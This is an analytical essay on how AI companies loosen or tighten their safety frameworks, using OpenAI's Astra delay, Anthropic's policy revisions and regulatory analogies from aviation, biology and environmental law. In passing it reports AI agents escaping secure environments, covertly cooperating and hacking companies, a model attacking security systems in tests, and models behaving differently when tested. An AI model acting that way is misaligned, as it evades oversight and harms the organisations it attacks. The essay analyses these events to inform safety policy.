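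Yet OpenAI paused only the work on the model that fell short of the new controls it announced the same day. That may satisfy the framework, since a halt can end once the company has specified adequate safeguards, but it is much less than a general halt. On 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Whether a few weeks counts as a "significant" slowdown is debatable. Karnofsky had in mind safeguards that might take years to build, and OpenAI's experience provides little evidence about whether a company would wait that long.

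The break-in had effects the framework had not provided for. OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing document, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it. The 2025 text had expected an update before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that threshold before the update, and OpenAI worked out many of the safeguards when the model already existed.

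The evidence is mixed on whether developers give in to pressure to understate a model's abilities. OpenAI restricted Astra when it could not rule out Critical abilities, although it knew this would cause delays. That counts against the claim that developers will always avoid findings that would delay them. But OpenAI confirmed that Astra had Critical abilities only in the announcement that declared the safeguards sufficient, when confirming it no longer risked a halt. OpenAI also judged both the abilities and the safeguards itself.

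OpenAI's published test results do not show what the delay achieved. In one test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. In another, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. These are large improvements, but the tests compare Astra with a different model, not with Astra before the delay. OpenAI credits some of the improvement in Astra's behaviour to long-running research, so Astra might have done nearly as well without the delay.

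OpenAI's slowdown somewhat supports the claim that slowing down can be a warning. The company told the US government in advance that it would delay the release, according to Axios. It could cite a real break-in and working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. Anthropic never had evidence this clear for biological weapons, so the case is weak evidence of how people would react to a pause based on inconclusive tests.

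When OpenAI slowed down alone, it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. In its three announcements, OpenAI did not invoke the clause that would have let it relax its safeguards because of a competitor, or estimate how much ground its rivals gained. Anthropic, which was well placed to benefit, postponed its own next model in November. OpenAI's example may not have influenced that decision, but two leading developers had now accepted delays of several weeks that no law required.

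## How a developer's interest affects the evidence for loosening

When OpenAI and Anthropic delayed models in 2026, they gave up time and money, which is some reason to believe they took the danger seriously. By contrast, a developer that wants to loosen its own framework gains from the change whether or not the old rule was too strict. Outsiders can therefore reasonably ask for more evidence before accepting a proposal to loosen than before accepting one to tighten, even if they think late and early triggers are equally bad.

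### What a proposal reveals

Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance that a threshold is too strict. The developer knows its models better than they do, so they can learn something from what it proposes. It would propose loosening with a probability of 0.9 if the threshold were too strict and 0.6 if it were not, since a looser rule saves it money either way. These probabilities are illustrative, as are those in the examples that follow. After the developer proposes loosening, the probability that the threshold is too strict is:

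(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

The proposal raises the probability that the threshold is too strict by only nine percentage points, to 39%, because the developer might well have proposed the change even if the threshold were not too strict. If an independent reviewer would endorse the change with a probability of 0.8 if the threshold were too strict and 0.2 if it were not, an endorsement would raise the probability from 39% to 72%.

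A proposal to tighten is different because it usually costs the developer money. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the threshold is too lax, and that the developer would have only a 40% chance of proposing to tighten it if it were too lax and a 2% chance if it were not. The proposal then raises the probability that the threshold is too lax to about 90%.

| What outsiders learn | Chance of this if the threshold is wrong | Chance of this if it is not | Resulting belief, starting from 30% |
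|---|---|---|---|
| The developer proposes loosening | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% |
| The developer proposes loosening, and an independent reviewer agrees | 0.8 for the reviewer | 0.2 for the reviewer | 72% |
| The developer proposes loosening, and a reviewer with the same bias agrees | 0.9 for the reviewer | 0.6 for the reviewer | 49% |
| The developer proposes a costly tightening | 0.4 | 0.02 | 90% |
| The developer proposes a tightening that costs it little | 0.4 | 0.3 | 36% |

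If making an unnecessary change to a threshold is as bad as failing to make a necessary one, a change makes sense once the probability that it is necessary passes 50%. The developer's word is then enough to justify a tightening that goes against the developer's interest, but not a loosening. A defender of symmetric recalibration can accept this, because the standard of proof is 50% in both directions and only the strength of the developer's word as evidence differs.

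A separate reason for caution is that loosening wrongly can do more harm than keeping a threshold that is too strict. If it is nine times as bad, the developer should loosen only when the probability that the threshold is too strict is above 90%. Agreement from a second independent reviewer, as accurate as the first, would raise that probability from 72% to 91%. One reviewer makes up for the developer's bias and the other brings the probability above 90%, so asking for both does not count the harm of a late trigger twice.

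When a developer proposes no change to a threshold, outsiders also gain good evidence that the threshold is not too strict, but poor evidence that it is strict enough. If the developer never asks to loosen it, the probability that it is too strict falls from 30% to about 10%. If the developer never offers to tighten it, the probability that it is too lax falls only to 21%.

### Evidence that the developer selects

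Developers usually supply the evidence for a change, so outsiders need to know how they chose it. Suppose a study would support loosening 80% of the time if a threshold were too strict and 20% of the time if it were not. One favourable study, announced before anyone knew the result, would raise the probability that the threshold is too strict from 30% to 63%. If the developer instead ran three such studies independently and published only a favourable one, the probability would rise only to 47%, because three studies would have a 49% chance of producing at least one favourable result even if the threshold were not too strict. Selective publication could therefore mislead outsiders even if every published figure were accurate. Developers can avoid this problem by announcing studies in advance and publishing all the results.

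The developer's motive matters less when outsiders can check the evidence themselves, for example by repeating the analysis on published data. But much of the evidence about security and unreleased models is confidential, so outsiders often have to trust either the developer or a reviewer.

A reviewer who shares the developer's bias adds little, as the table shows, and developers often choose and pay their reviewers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It found that payments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind limited the independence of their outside testing, and that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave all 12 companies a zero on whether they promised not to interfere with outside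 evaluators' reports. Anthropic committed to a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were sound.

The same reasoning applies to critics. A campaigner might have a 95% chance of calling a threshold too lax if it is, and an 80% chance if it isn't. Someone who thinks there is a 30% probability that the threshold is too lax should then raise it to only 34% on hearing the campaigner's criticism. Critics who nearly always reach the same conclusion therefore need to offer evidence that other people can check.

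### Promises that a company can change when they bind

A developer's interest also affects whether anyone should believe its commitments. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the people who made it will have reason to abandon it when it is time to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected happens. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the idea famous in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977).

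Kydland and Prescott give the example of a government that would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. It can announce that it won't pay for dams to protect houses there. But once people have built houses, protecting them becomes the best policy. People foresee this, so they build. The government makes the best choice at each point and still ends up with a worse result than if it had been unable to change its mind. Kydland and Prescott assumed a well-meaning government, so the problem doesn't depend on bad faith.

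A promise to halt AI development can fail in the same way. Suppose a company would gain 10 from making the promise, because staff and governments would trust it more. There is a 20% chance that a model will reach the threshold, and the company would then lose 30 by halting. The promise is worth making, since the expected loss is only 6. But when a model reaches the threshold, the company has already had the benefit of the trust, so it will halt only if it would lose more than 30 by breaking the promise. If it would lose only 15, people who can work this out in advance won't believe the promise, and the company won't gain their trust.

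Oliver Habryka made essentially this objection in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. In his view, whether Anthropic would pause really depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea, because otherwise they would change the policy. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company and that he should hold it to its thresholds.

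Habryka was arguing with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier defended the RSP by pointing to its explicit conditions for a pause. Hubinger replied that he had described what the policy required at the time, not whether Anthropic might change it. He added that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by becoming regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely. Even if Hubinger described the text correctly, that doesn't answer Habryka's objection that people could learn little from it about what Anthropic would do. Habryka also pointed out that a prediction market they had created together made no exception for a change in the policy.

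In a post that was not a reply to Habryka, Karnofsky addresses the same worry by asking people to judge each revision on its merits. Kydland and Prescott warned about this kind of discretion. In their flood plain example, building the dam is the right decision on the merits once the houses are there, and people build the houses because they expect the government to build the dam.

Karnofsky has a reasonable answer. Kydland and Prescott assumed that the government could identify a good rule in advance, but he doubts that anyone can yet write a good rule for when one company should pause.

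He also never expected the policies to work mainly by binding companies. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He thinks a company will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public goal, even if it could change the goal. He says that when Anthropic staff consider changing a classifier or exempting a customer from it, someone often points out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report on the ASL-3 safeguards.

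That is some evidence that having to explain a change can restrain a company. But the restraint depends on the company expecting criticism, and Karnofsky also wants people to stop presuming that loosening is bad. If they stopped, a company would expect less criticism when it loosened a rule for a poor reason, especially if outsiders could not check the reason.

Kydland and Prescott proposed making economic policy rules slow to change except in emergencies, for example by having new rules take effect only after two years. A developer could let tightening take effect at once but make loosening wait until six months after publication. Anthropic can currently publish a change as late as the day it takes effect. A delay would remove much of the benefit of loosening a rule just before it applied, but a developer whose rule really was triggered too early would have to keep following it for another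 six months.

The delay would also make proposals to loosen more informative. If it reduced the chance of an unnecessary proposal from 0.6 to 0.2, a proposal would raise the probability in the first example from 30% to 66%, instead of to 39%.

### Changes made just before a rule applied

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the list of insiders that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Eight days later, the company activated ASL-3 for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic describes the version 2.2 change as a "minor revision" to a footnote.

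The timing shows that the broader standard never applied to any model, but not that Anthropic narrowed the standard because it could not meet it. Karnofsky doubted that protection against sophisticated employees was realistic, which fits that explanation. But staff had also disagreed about whether the standard covered such employees, so Anthropic may have been settling a real ambiguity before it had to comply.

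Honest corrections to a rule often come shortly before a deadline, because that is when engineers have to work out exactly what the rule requires. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company loosened a rule for its own convenience. If half of convenient changes come in the last fortnight before a deadline, compared with a quarter of honest corrections, a change in that fortnight has a 46% chance of being one of convenience. That is a reason to look more closely, but an honest correction is still slightly more likely.

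Better evidence would be an analysis of insider threats written well before the deadline, or an outside expert's judgement that the excluded attackers mattered little. Anthropic's published reason was that jailbreaks were a more likely route to biological weapons than theft, but outsiders cannot easily test this without knowing how an insider might steal the weights. The company could also have kept the broader standard and admitted that it fell short, just as it admitted in 2024 that it had completed some evaluations late.

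The AI-research threshold changed at a similarly convenient time. Before version 3.0, Anthropic had two such thresholds. If a model reached the lower one, meaning it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. As Williams and Freund explain, version 3.0 replaced both thresholds with one, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. That was previously the definition of the higher threshold. Anthropic now recommends a similar argument for the whole industry but no longer promises to produce one itself, though its Risk Reports may include some of the same material.

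Anthropic removed the lower threshold two weeks after announcing, with some doubt, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. In Anthropic's favour, it published a sabotage report for that model, keeping a promise it made when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 to write one for every clearly more capable frontier model.

Karnofsky had begun pushing for version 3.0 a year earlier, so it was not a hurried response to Opus 4.6. But the company still had an interest in the change. Karnofsky thought that a change at the last possible moment would send other companies a much worse signal than a principled revision, and that this moment might come fairly soon.

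That is a good argument for revising a bad rule early. It also means that revising a rule several months before it would have applied does not show that the company was indifferent to the consequences. In November 2026, less than nine months after version 3.0, Anthropic declared that it had met the new threshold. If the old policy had still been in force, the company would probably have had to choose between slowing down and using the policy's escape clause.

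Karnofsky gathered private feedback on drafts of the new policy and published long answers to people's questions. This is more explanation than companies usually give for such changes. But Anthropic did not need approval from anyone independent of its own governance bodies, so outsiders had to judge the change mainly from the arguments of the people who wanted it.

### Categories that companies dropped or added

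A company can also loosen its framework by no longer tracking a danger. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the main categories of its Preparedness Framework. The 2023 version had tracked how well models could change people's beliefs or behaviour, alongside cyberattacks, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other means, including investigating misuse and limiting political campaigning with its products. It also moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a list of areas for further research.

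OpenAI had already rated some models, including o1, "Medium" for persuasion. Under the old framework, it could not release a model with the next rating up unless safeguards lowered that rating. OpenAI dropped the category before it had blocked any model, but when some models were only one level below the rating that could block them. It did give general conditions that a risk must meet to be a main category, including that the harm be severe and measurable. Those conditions would be sensible even for a company with nothing to gain, but OpenAI itself judged that persuasion failed them.

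Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction. The Future of Life Institute credits it with adding manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company to its framework. Persuasion and manipulation are closely related, and both companies could read the same published research, so evidently that research did not make either decision necessary.

Adding a category barely restricts a company if the category is unlikely to stop anything, so Google DeepMind's additions may go against its interest less than they appear to. The institute's reviewers wanted measurable thresholds and found it unclear which body within Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives. The additions are therefore closer to the tightening in the first table that required little sacrifice, which raised the probability only to 36%. They would be stronger evidence if the company later delayed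 a valuable model because of them.

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy, though they suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Cyber operations had never been a formal category, only an ability that Anthropic was actively assessing. Within a few months, the company's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Anthropic restricted access to the model even though it had removed the references. But without a stated reason for the removals, outsiders had little to judge them by other than Anthropic's decision to make them.

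### OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes newly revealed details of what the agents did before the attack and demands from members of Congress for urgent action. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies.

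A company under this much pressure has a reason to promise stricter controls whether or not its earlier rules were too lax. Suppose it would make that promise with probability 0.9 if the rules were too lax and 0.3 if they were not. The promise would then raise the probability that the rules were too lax from 30% to 56%, far below the 90% for a costly tightening that nobody had demanded. But outsiders could examine the break-in itself, so they did not have to infer the danger from OpenAI's promises.

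The break-in shows that OpenAI failed to contain its agents during a test, and that models it had not classed as Critical could break into a real company. This suggests that the Critical threshold may have been set too high, but doesn't prove it, because better containment might have prevented the attack without a change to the threshold.

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra are better evidence of what the company believed than its announcement that the model may have Critical abilities. The restrictions delayed valuable work on a model that outsiders had no way to test. Such an announcement can also serve as advertising, because customers may want the most powerful model available.

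### Four companies that weakened promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own as their models approached dangerous levels. Some had made these promises depend on what competitors did.

To produce the index, the institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. It then asked seven outside experts to grade each company from A to F in the areas they knew best, using fixed standards rather than comparing the companies with each other. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, the institute used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, which had lowered Anthropic's rating in 2024, but the panel did the grading.

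Anthropic's framework received the best grade, a B−, ahead of those of OpenAI (C+), Google DeepMind (C) and Meta (C−). A company can therefore weaken its most important promise and still have the strongest framework of those compared. The reviewers nevertheless recommended that Anthropic reverse the change.

Part of the finding is less widely shared among the reviewers than the headlines suggest. The institute's summary attributes to "reviewers" the view that these changes have undermined safety frameworks "across the board", and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) attributes it to the panel. In the detailed discussion, however, that view comes from one reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic. The discussion also credits a single reviewer with the observations about the other three companies. The institute keeps individual grades confidential,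 so readers cannot tell how many of the seven reviewers agreed.

This matters more for the claim that the changes did harm, which requires judgement, than for the claim that the promises became weaker, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts. The institute has a position of its own, since one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. It also relied mostly on public information and could not verify what companies said about themselves. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey.

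All four companies weakened their promises to pause. If each had been equally likely to strengthen or weaken its promise, and had decided independently, this would have happened only one time in 16. But they did not decide independently, because they faced the same competition and a similar political climate, and some may have followed Anthropic. Chance is a poor explanation for the shared direction, but we cannot tell from this whether the companies were following their own interests or had learned the same lesson from commitments that did not work.

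The institute also found that these companies published more detailed frameworks over the same period. Adding detail costs them fairly little, while the promise they weakened could cost them the most. Self-interest would produce this pattern, but so would following Karnofsky's advice to seek the most risk reduction for each unit of business pain. The clearest way to tell the two explanations apart would be to see whether a company keeps a safeguard that is expensive but known to prevent a great deal of harm, as a company following his advice should. Nobody has measured how much harm a promise to pause would prevent, so four companies weakening theirs doesn't show which explanation is right.

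## Safety rules in other fields that were loosened or tightened

AI companies have been revising their safety frameworks for only about three years, so there has been little time to see how the looser rules turn out. Other fields have longer records. US officials relaxed strict rules on genetic engineering starting in 1978, and on long flights by twin-engine airliners between 1977 and 2007. The disasters people had feared did not follow in either case.

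### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy this recombinant DNA inside bacteria, mostly *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape from a laboratory and spread. In 1974, a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone the most worrying experiments until scientists had met to discuss the risks.

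About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), they recommended matching the containment of each experiment to its "perceived hypothetical risk". Containment could be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, such as a weakened strain of bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists thought experience might dispel many of their fears, but they wanted to start with strict standards because they knew so little.

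The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on these recommendations in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and ruled out some work, including any deliberate release of modified organisms into the environment. Some critics thought even these rules were too lax. Time's *Doomsday* describes how the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, encouraged by the biologists George Wald and Ruth Hubbard, tried to halt the research at Harvard. The city eventually allowed it with some extra safeguards, after a panel of residents studied the question.

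Most of the evidence for relaxing the guidelines concerned K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades. When volunteers swallowed it, it usually disappeared from their gut within days. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether added DNA could make K-12 dangerous. Their chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported unanimous agreement that added DNA could not make K-12 cause epidemics. NIH proposed looser guidelines in July 1978, held a public hearing, and adopted a major revision in December. The government added more members from outside science to the committee that advised NIH.

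The most direct experiment came slightly later, when NIH scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into K-12 and tested the bacteria on mice in a maximum-containment laboratory. The live bacteria did not infect the mice, whether eaten or injected. Some other preparations of the copied viral DNA did cause infections when injected. The scientists published these results in March 1979, and NIH further relaxed the rules for most K-12 experiments in 1980.

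Some people who had been at Falmouth complained that Gorbach's report left out the possibility that K-12 would pass its new DNA to hardier bacteria. Other critics said that the polyoma experiment covered only one virus and one weak strain, and that the infections it produced deserved more attention. NIH also had some of the same conflict of interest as an AI developer, because it was regulating research that it paid for and wanted to succeed. It adopted the first major relaxation of its rules before it had published its best experiment, relying largely on expert judgement.

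Even so, NIH had better grounds for loosening its rules than the lack of an accident. Its evidence concerned a specific strain, K-12, and a specific way it might cause harm. NIH relaxed the rules for particular kinds of experiment, so evidence that K-12 was feeble did not lead to looser rules for dangerous microbes. It then revised the guidelines about every three months, which made each step small. In 1982 it loosened them again but rejected a proposal to make them voluntary for the researchers it funded.

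The case also illustrates the earlier result that a wide safety margin should shrink as uncertainty does. The scientists at Asilomar set high standards because they knew little about the risks, and by 1978 they knew more. If loosening the rules had been banned, laboratories would still have to use expensive containment for experiments that students now do in class.

### Twin-engine airliners

Until 1977, US airlines generally could not fly a twin-engine plane more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at the plane's speed on one engine. The rule was meant to limit how long a plane would have to fly on one engine if the other failed. As jet engines became much more reliable, airlines pressed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to fly further from land. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the agency extended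 the limit.

| Year | Longest diversion allowed | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 75 minutes | Caribbean routes |
| 1985 | 120 minutes | FAA approval of both the aircraft with its engines and the airline |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | A lower rate of engine shutdowns, and normally a year's experience at 120 minutes |
| 2000 | 207 minutes | North Pacific routes, when weather or airport conditions ruled out a 180-minute limit |
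| 2007 | 240 minutes or more in certain regions | Extra equipment and planning, including satellite voice communication |

Chiles (2007) writes in *ETOPS Redefined* that the 1985 step opened the North Atlantic to twin-engine planes. Before granting an extension, the FAA usually wanted at least 250,000 engine-hours of experience with the same type of aircraft and engine. It examined why engines had shut down in flight and required airlines to make the resulting corrections. It also checked systems unrelated to the engines. For example, cargo fire suppression equipment had to last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes.

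Engines also had to be more reliable for the longer limit. A type of aircraft and engine could qualify for 120 minutes with about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, but it needed 0.02 or fewer to qualify for 180. If engines fail independently and at a constant rate, the chance of losing the remaining engine during the longest permitted diversion is:

120 minutes: 2 × 0.05/1,000 = 0.00010, or 1 in 10,000

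180 minutes: 3 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000

The first engine is also 60% less likely to fail, so for flights of the same length, the chance of losing both engines falls by about three-quarters, even though the plane may be an hour further from an airport. The FAA loosened the limit on distance but required lower risk in return. Campos wanted something similar from AI developers.

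The FAA kept checking after it granted an extension. Manufacturers had to track the engine shutdown rate across the world fleet, averaged over the previous 12 months. If the rate rose above the target, the FAA would ask what they were doing about it and could order changes or withdraw the approval. The agency treated individual airlines more flexibly, because one failure can sharply raise the rate in a small fleet. An airline with 100 twin-engine planes that each fly 10 hours a day could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours, but an airline with 10 such planes would exceed that rate after one. The FAA therefore promised not to revoke an airline's approval because of the rate alone. It would look for a common cause, and could shorten the airline's limit or revoke its approval until the airline fixed the problem.

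In April 2018, the FAA cut the ETOPS limit for some Boeing 787s from 330 minutes to 140, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). These planes had Rolls-Royce engines with blades that could vibrate and crack at high thrust. As the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explains, a pilot who loses one engine normally increases the thrust of the other, so the first failure could help cause the second. The calculation above assumes that this does not happen.

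The order took effect on the day the FAA published it, and airlines had three days to change their flight manuals. The FAA invited comments only afterwards. Loosening took much longer. The agency asked for comments on the 207-minute limit in April 1999, responded to them the following January in *207-Minute Extended Range Operations With Two-Engine Aircraft (ETOPS)* (2000), and issued the policy in March. It gave the public more time to object when it was relaxing a rule, as a waiting period for loosening would in an AI framework.

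Loosening the limits on twin-engine flights was defensible even though airlines wanted longer routes, because engine shutdowns were easy to count and the FAA decided how much loosening the record justified. By 2004, twin-engine planes were making over 1,000 extended flights a day, up from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985, and engine shutdown rates had fallen by more than half. The FAA credits some of that improvement to its own requirement that manufacturers fix the causes of shutdowns to keep their approvals. The FAA did rely heavily on the industry, since it based the 2007 rule on a draft from a committee of more than 50 people that included representatives of airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and accident victims' families.

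The same 2007 rule tightened the requirements for planes with three or four engines. Their operators objected that 35 years of safe flying showed new rules were unnecessary. The FAA replied that airlines were crossing the poles more often and that some remote airports where a plane could land in an emergency had closed. Extra engines also help little if a cabin loses pressure, because the plane has to descend to an altitude where it burns more fuel. Of 73 such events on Boeing planes at cruising altitude between 1980 and 2000, 33 involved planes with more than two engines. A good safety record is weaker evidence when the activity has changed, as it has for an AI company whose new models can do much more than its old ones.

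### Alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in a 2013 European Environment Agency review, examined 88 cases in which someone had claimed that a government overreacted to a risk to health or the environment, and upheld the claim in four. Recombinant DNA and long flights might suggest that strict safety rules usually turn out to be stricter than necessary, and this study is the best-known evidence against that.

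The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", looked at relevant websites, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (a probability of 67–95% on their scale) that the risk was not real. They relied on international scientific reviews where they could, then on national ones, and otherwise on their own reading of the research.

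| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 |
| The government had not acted | 11 |
| The claim ignored other relevant risks | 7 |
| Reducing the risk would create or worsen another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The review is good evidence that people often call precautions needless when they are not. Critics had dismissed acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, but Hansen and Tickner classed all three as real risks. Of the 32 cases that turned out to be either real risks or false alarms, only four (12.5%) were false alarms. This supports outsiders' suspicion when an AI company claims that a rule is too strict.

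But the review cannot show that only 4 in 88 precautions are unnecessary. Hansen and Tickner collected complaints, mostly from a handful of books and reports by critics of regulation, rather than a random sample of precautions. The review therefore leaves out precautions that nobody complained about. Many of those were probably justified, but some were needless, such as a rule that stopped a company from developing a medicine that nobody knew they could have had.

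The definition also makes a false alarm hard to establish. It excludes expensive rules against real but tiny risks, which many critics of precaution have in mind, and rules that reduced one danger by creating a greater one. The largest group, 32 cases, was still unsettled. If all 32 risks proved unreal, the share of false alarms among the settled cases would rise from 12.5% to about 56%. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published the whole list so that people could check it. The publisher also takes a side. In the same report, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the opposition to the precautionary principle to vested interests and to scientists who demand too much proof.

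Two of the four false alarms show how such mistakes happen. In January 1976, a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at an army base in New Jersey and killed one. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an outbreak. According to some accounts, the head of the Center for Disease Control and a few others discussed this privately and rejected it, because too many people might fall ill before they could be vaccinated.

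Officials suspended the programme in December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine. They had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. The pandemic never came. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate may still have been reasonable given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. Storing the vaccine would have let officials wait and vaccinate later if necessary, but only if they could have distributed it fast enough.

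The other case was saccharin, an artificial sweetener. From 1977 the United States required a warning label because saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism was probably irrelevant to humans, and the government dropped the label. Nobody could have known this in 1977, so the label was a sensible precaution at the time. Hansen and Tickner therefore recommend that regulators plan to re-evaluate their decisions and be ready to change them. They argue in their review that people worry too much about false alarms, but they still support loosening a rule when good evidence arrives.

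### Laws that make one direction harder

Some laws deliberately make a rule harder to loosen than to tighten. The US Clean Water Act requires factories and sewage works to have permits that limit the pollution they release into rivers, lakes and coastal waters. In 1987 Congress added a section to prevent "backsliding", which means replacing a permit's limits with weaker ones.

The section explicitly covers limits that officials set without knowing enough. When no national standard exists for an industry, an official may have to set a factory's limit by professional judgement. If the EPA later issues a less strict national standard, the factory cannot use it to get a weaker permit. The original limit therefore generally stays in force even though the new standard is better informed, which is close to the policy proposed in the precautionary reply.

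However, an official may loosen such a limit after discovering a technical mistake or a misinterpretation of the law. New information can also justify loosening if it was unavailable when the official issued the permit and would have justified a weaker limit then. Revised regulations, guidance and test methods do not count as new information. This exclusion prevents a regulator from weakening permits merely by changing how it measures pollution, but it could also block a good correction, because a more accurate test can show that an old limit was needlessly strict.

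Another exception covers a factory that has installed the treatment equipment needed to meet its limit and run it properly, but still falls short. Its new permit may reflect the level it actually achieved. Under every exception, the permit may not be weaker than the national standards in force or allow the water to fall below its required quality.

An AI framework with these rules would distinguish between changes that developers have made. Anthropic could probably have loosened its threshold for autonomous replication if it had published evidence that the original was a mistake. It could not have abandoned a security standard merely because it expected the standard to be impossible to meet; it would have had to build the best protection it could and then show how far short it fell. Changes made in response to competition are harder to classify. The Clean Water Act allows weaker limits because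 of events that a factory cannot control and has no reasonable way to remedy, and a developer might argue that a reckless rival is such an event. An outside body would have to judge whether that was true, because otherwise the exception would become another escape clause.

The US Department of Energy sets minimum efficiency standards for household appliances such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and since 1987 federal law has barred it from weakening them. In January 2001 the department published a stricter standard for central air conditioners. After a change of government, it replaced that standard with a weaker one in 2002, before the stricter one had applied to any product. A federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that the ban had protected the stricter standard from the time it was published. A similar rule for AI frameworks would stop a developer from announcing a demanding commitment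 and then weakening it just before a model reached the threshold at which it applied.

This ban is tolerable partly because the department must show that a new standard is technically feasible and economically justified before adopting it. An overly strict standard also does limited harm, since at worst people might pay too much for an air conditioner or put up with one they like less. Many AI thresholds began as guesses that passed no comparable test, and a mistaken halt could do far more harm.

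The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, must usually justify imposing new requirements on plants it has already approved. Under its backfit rule, as adopted in 1988, the NRC must show that a change would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost. It does not have to meet this test if the change is necessary to protect the public adequately or to make a plant comply with existing rules. An appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it could have allowed the NRC to consider cost when deciding what protection was adequate.

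| Law | Loosening a requirement | Tightening a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act permits | Banned except in listed circumstances, and never below a fixed floor | Allowed through the ordinary permit process |
| Appliance efficiency | Banned | Allowed if feasible and economically justified |
| Nuclear backfit rule | Not restricted by this rule | Allowed if the extra protection is substantial and worth the cost, or if the public would otherwise lack adequate protection |

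The backfit rule has a justification beyond industry's interests. Rebuilding part of a working reactor is expensive and can introduce new faults, and the owner cannot recover the money if the change proves pointless. Pindyck's argument for delaying an irreversible precaution therefore applies. The rule also depends on an outside regulator having already found the plant adequately safe. No regulator has made such a finding about frontier AI models, so there is no approved level of safety from which critics should have to justify tightening. The rule is a better model for narrower questions, such as whether a developer with adequate security should rebuild its data centres for a small improvement.

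### What AI frameworks can copy

Loosening the rules for airliners and recombinant DNA depended on the hazards staying much the same while people studied them. Manufacturers could measure an engine type's shutdown rate over years, and the K-12 bacteria remained a feeble strain. AI developers, however, replace their models every few months. The risk from a single model can also change, because users give it new tools and attackers keep looking for ways around its safeguards. Unlike an engine or a bacterium, a model may also exploit weaknesses in its safety tests or behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

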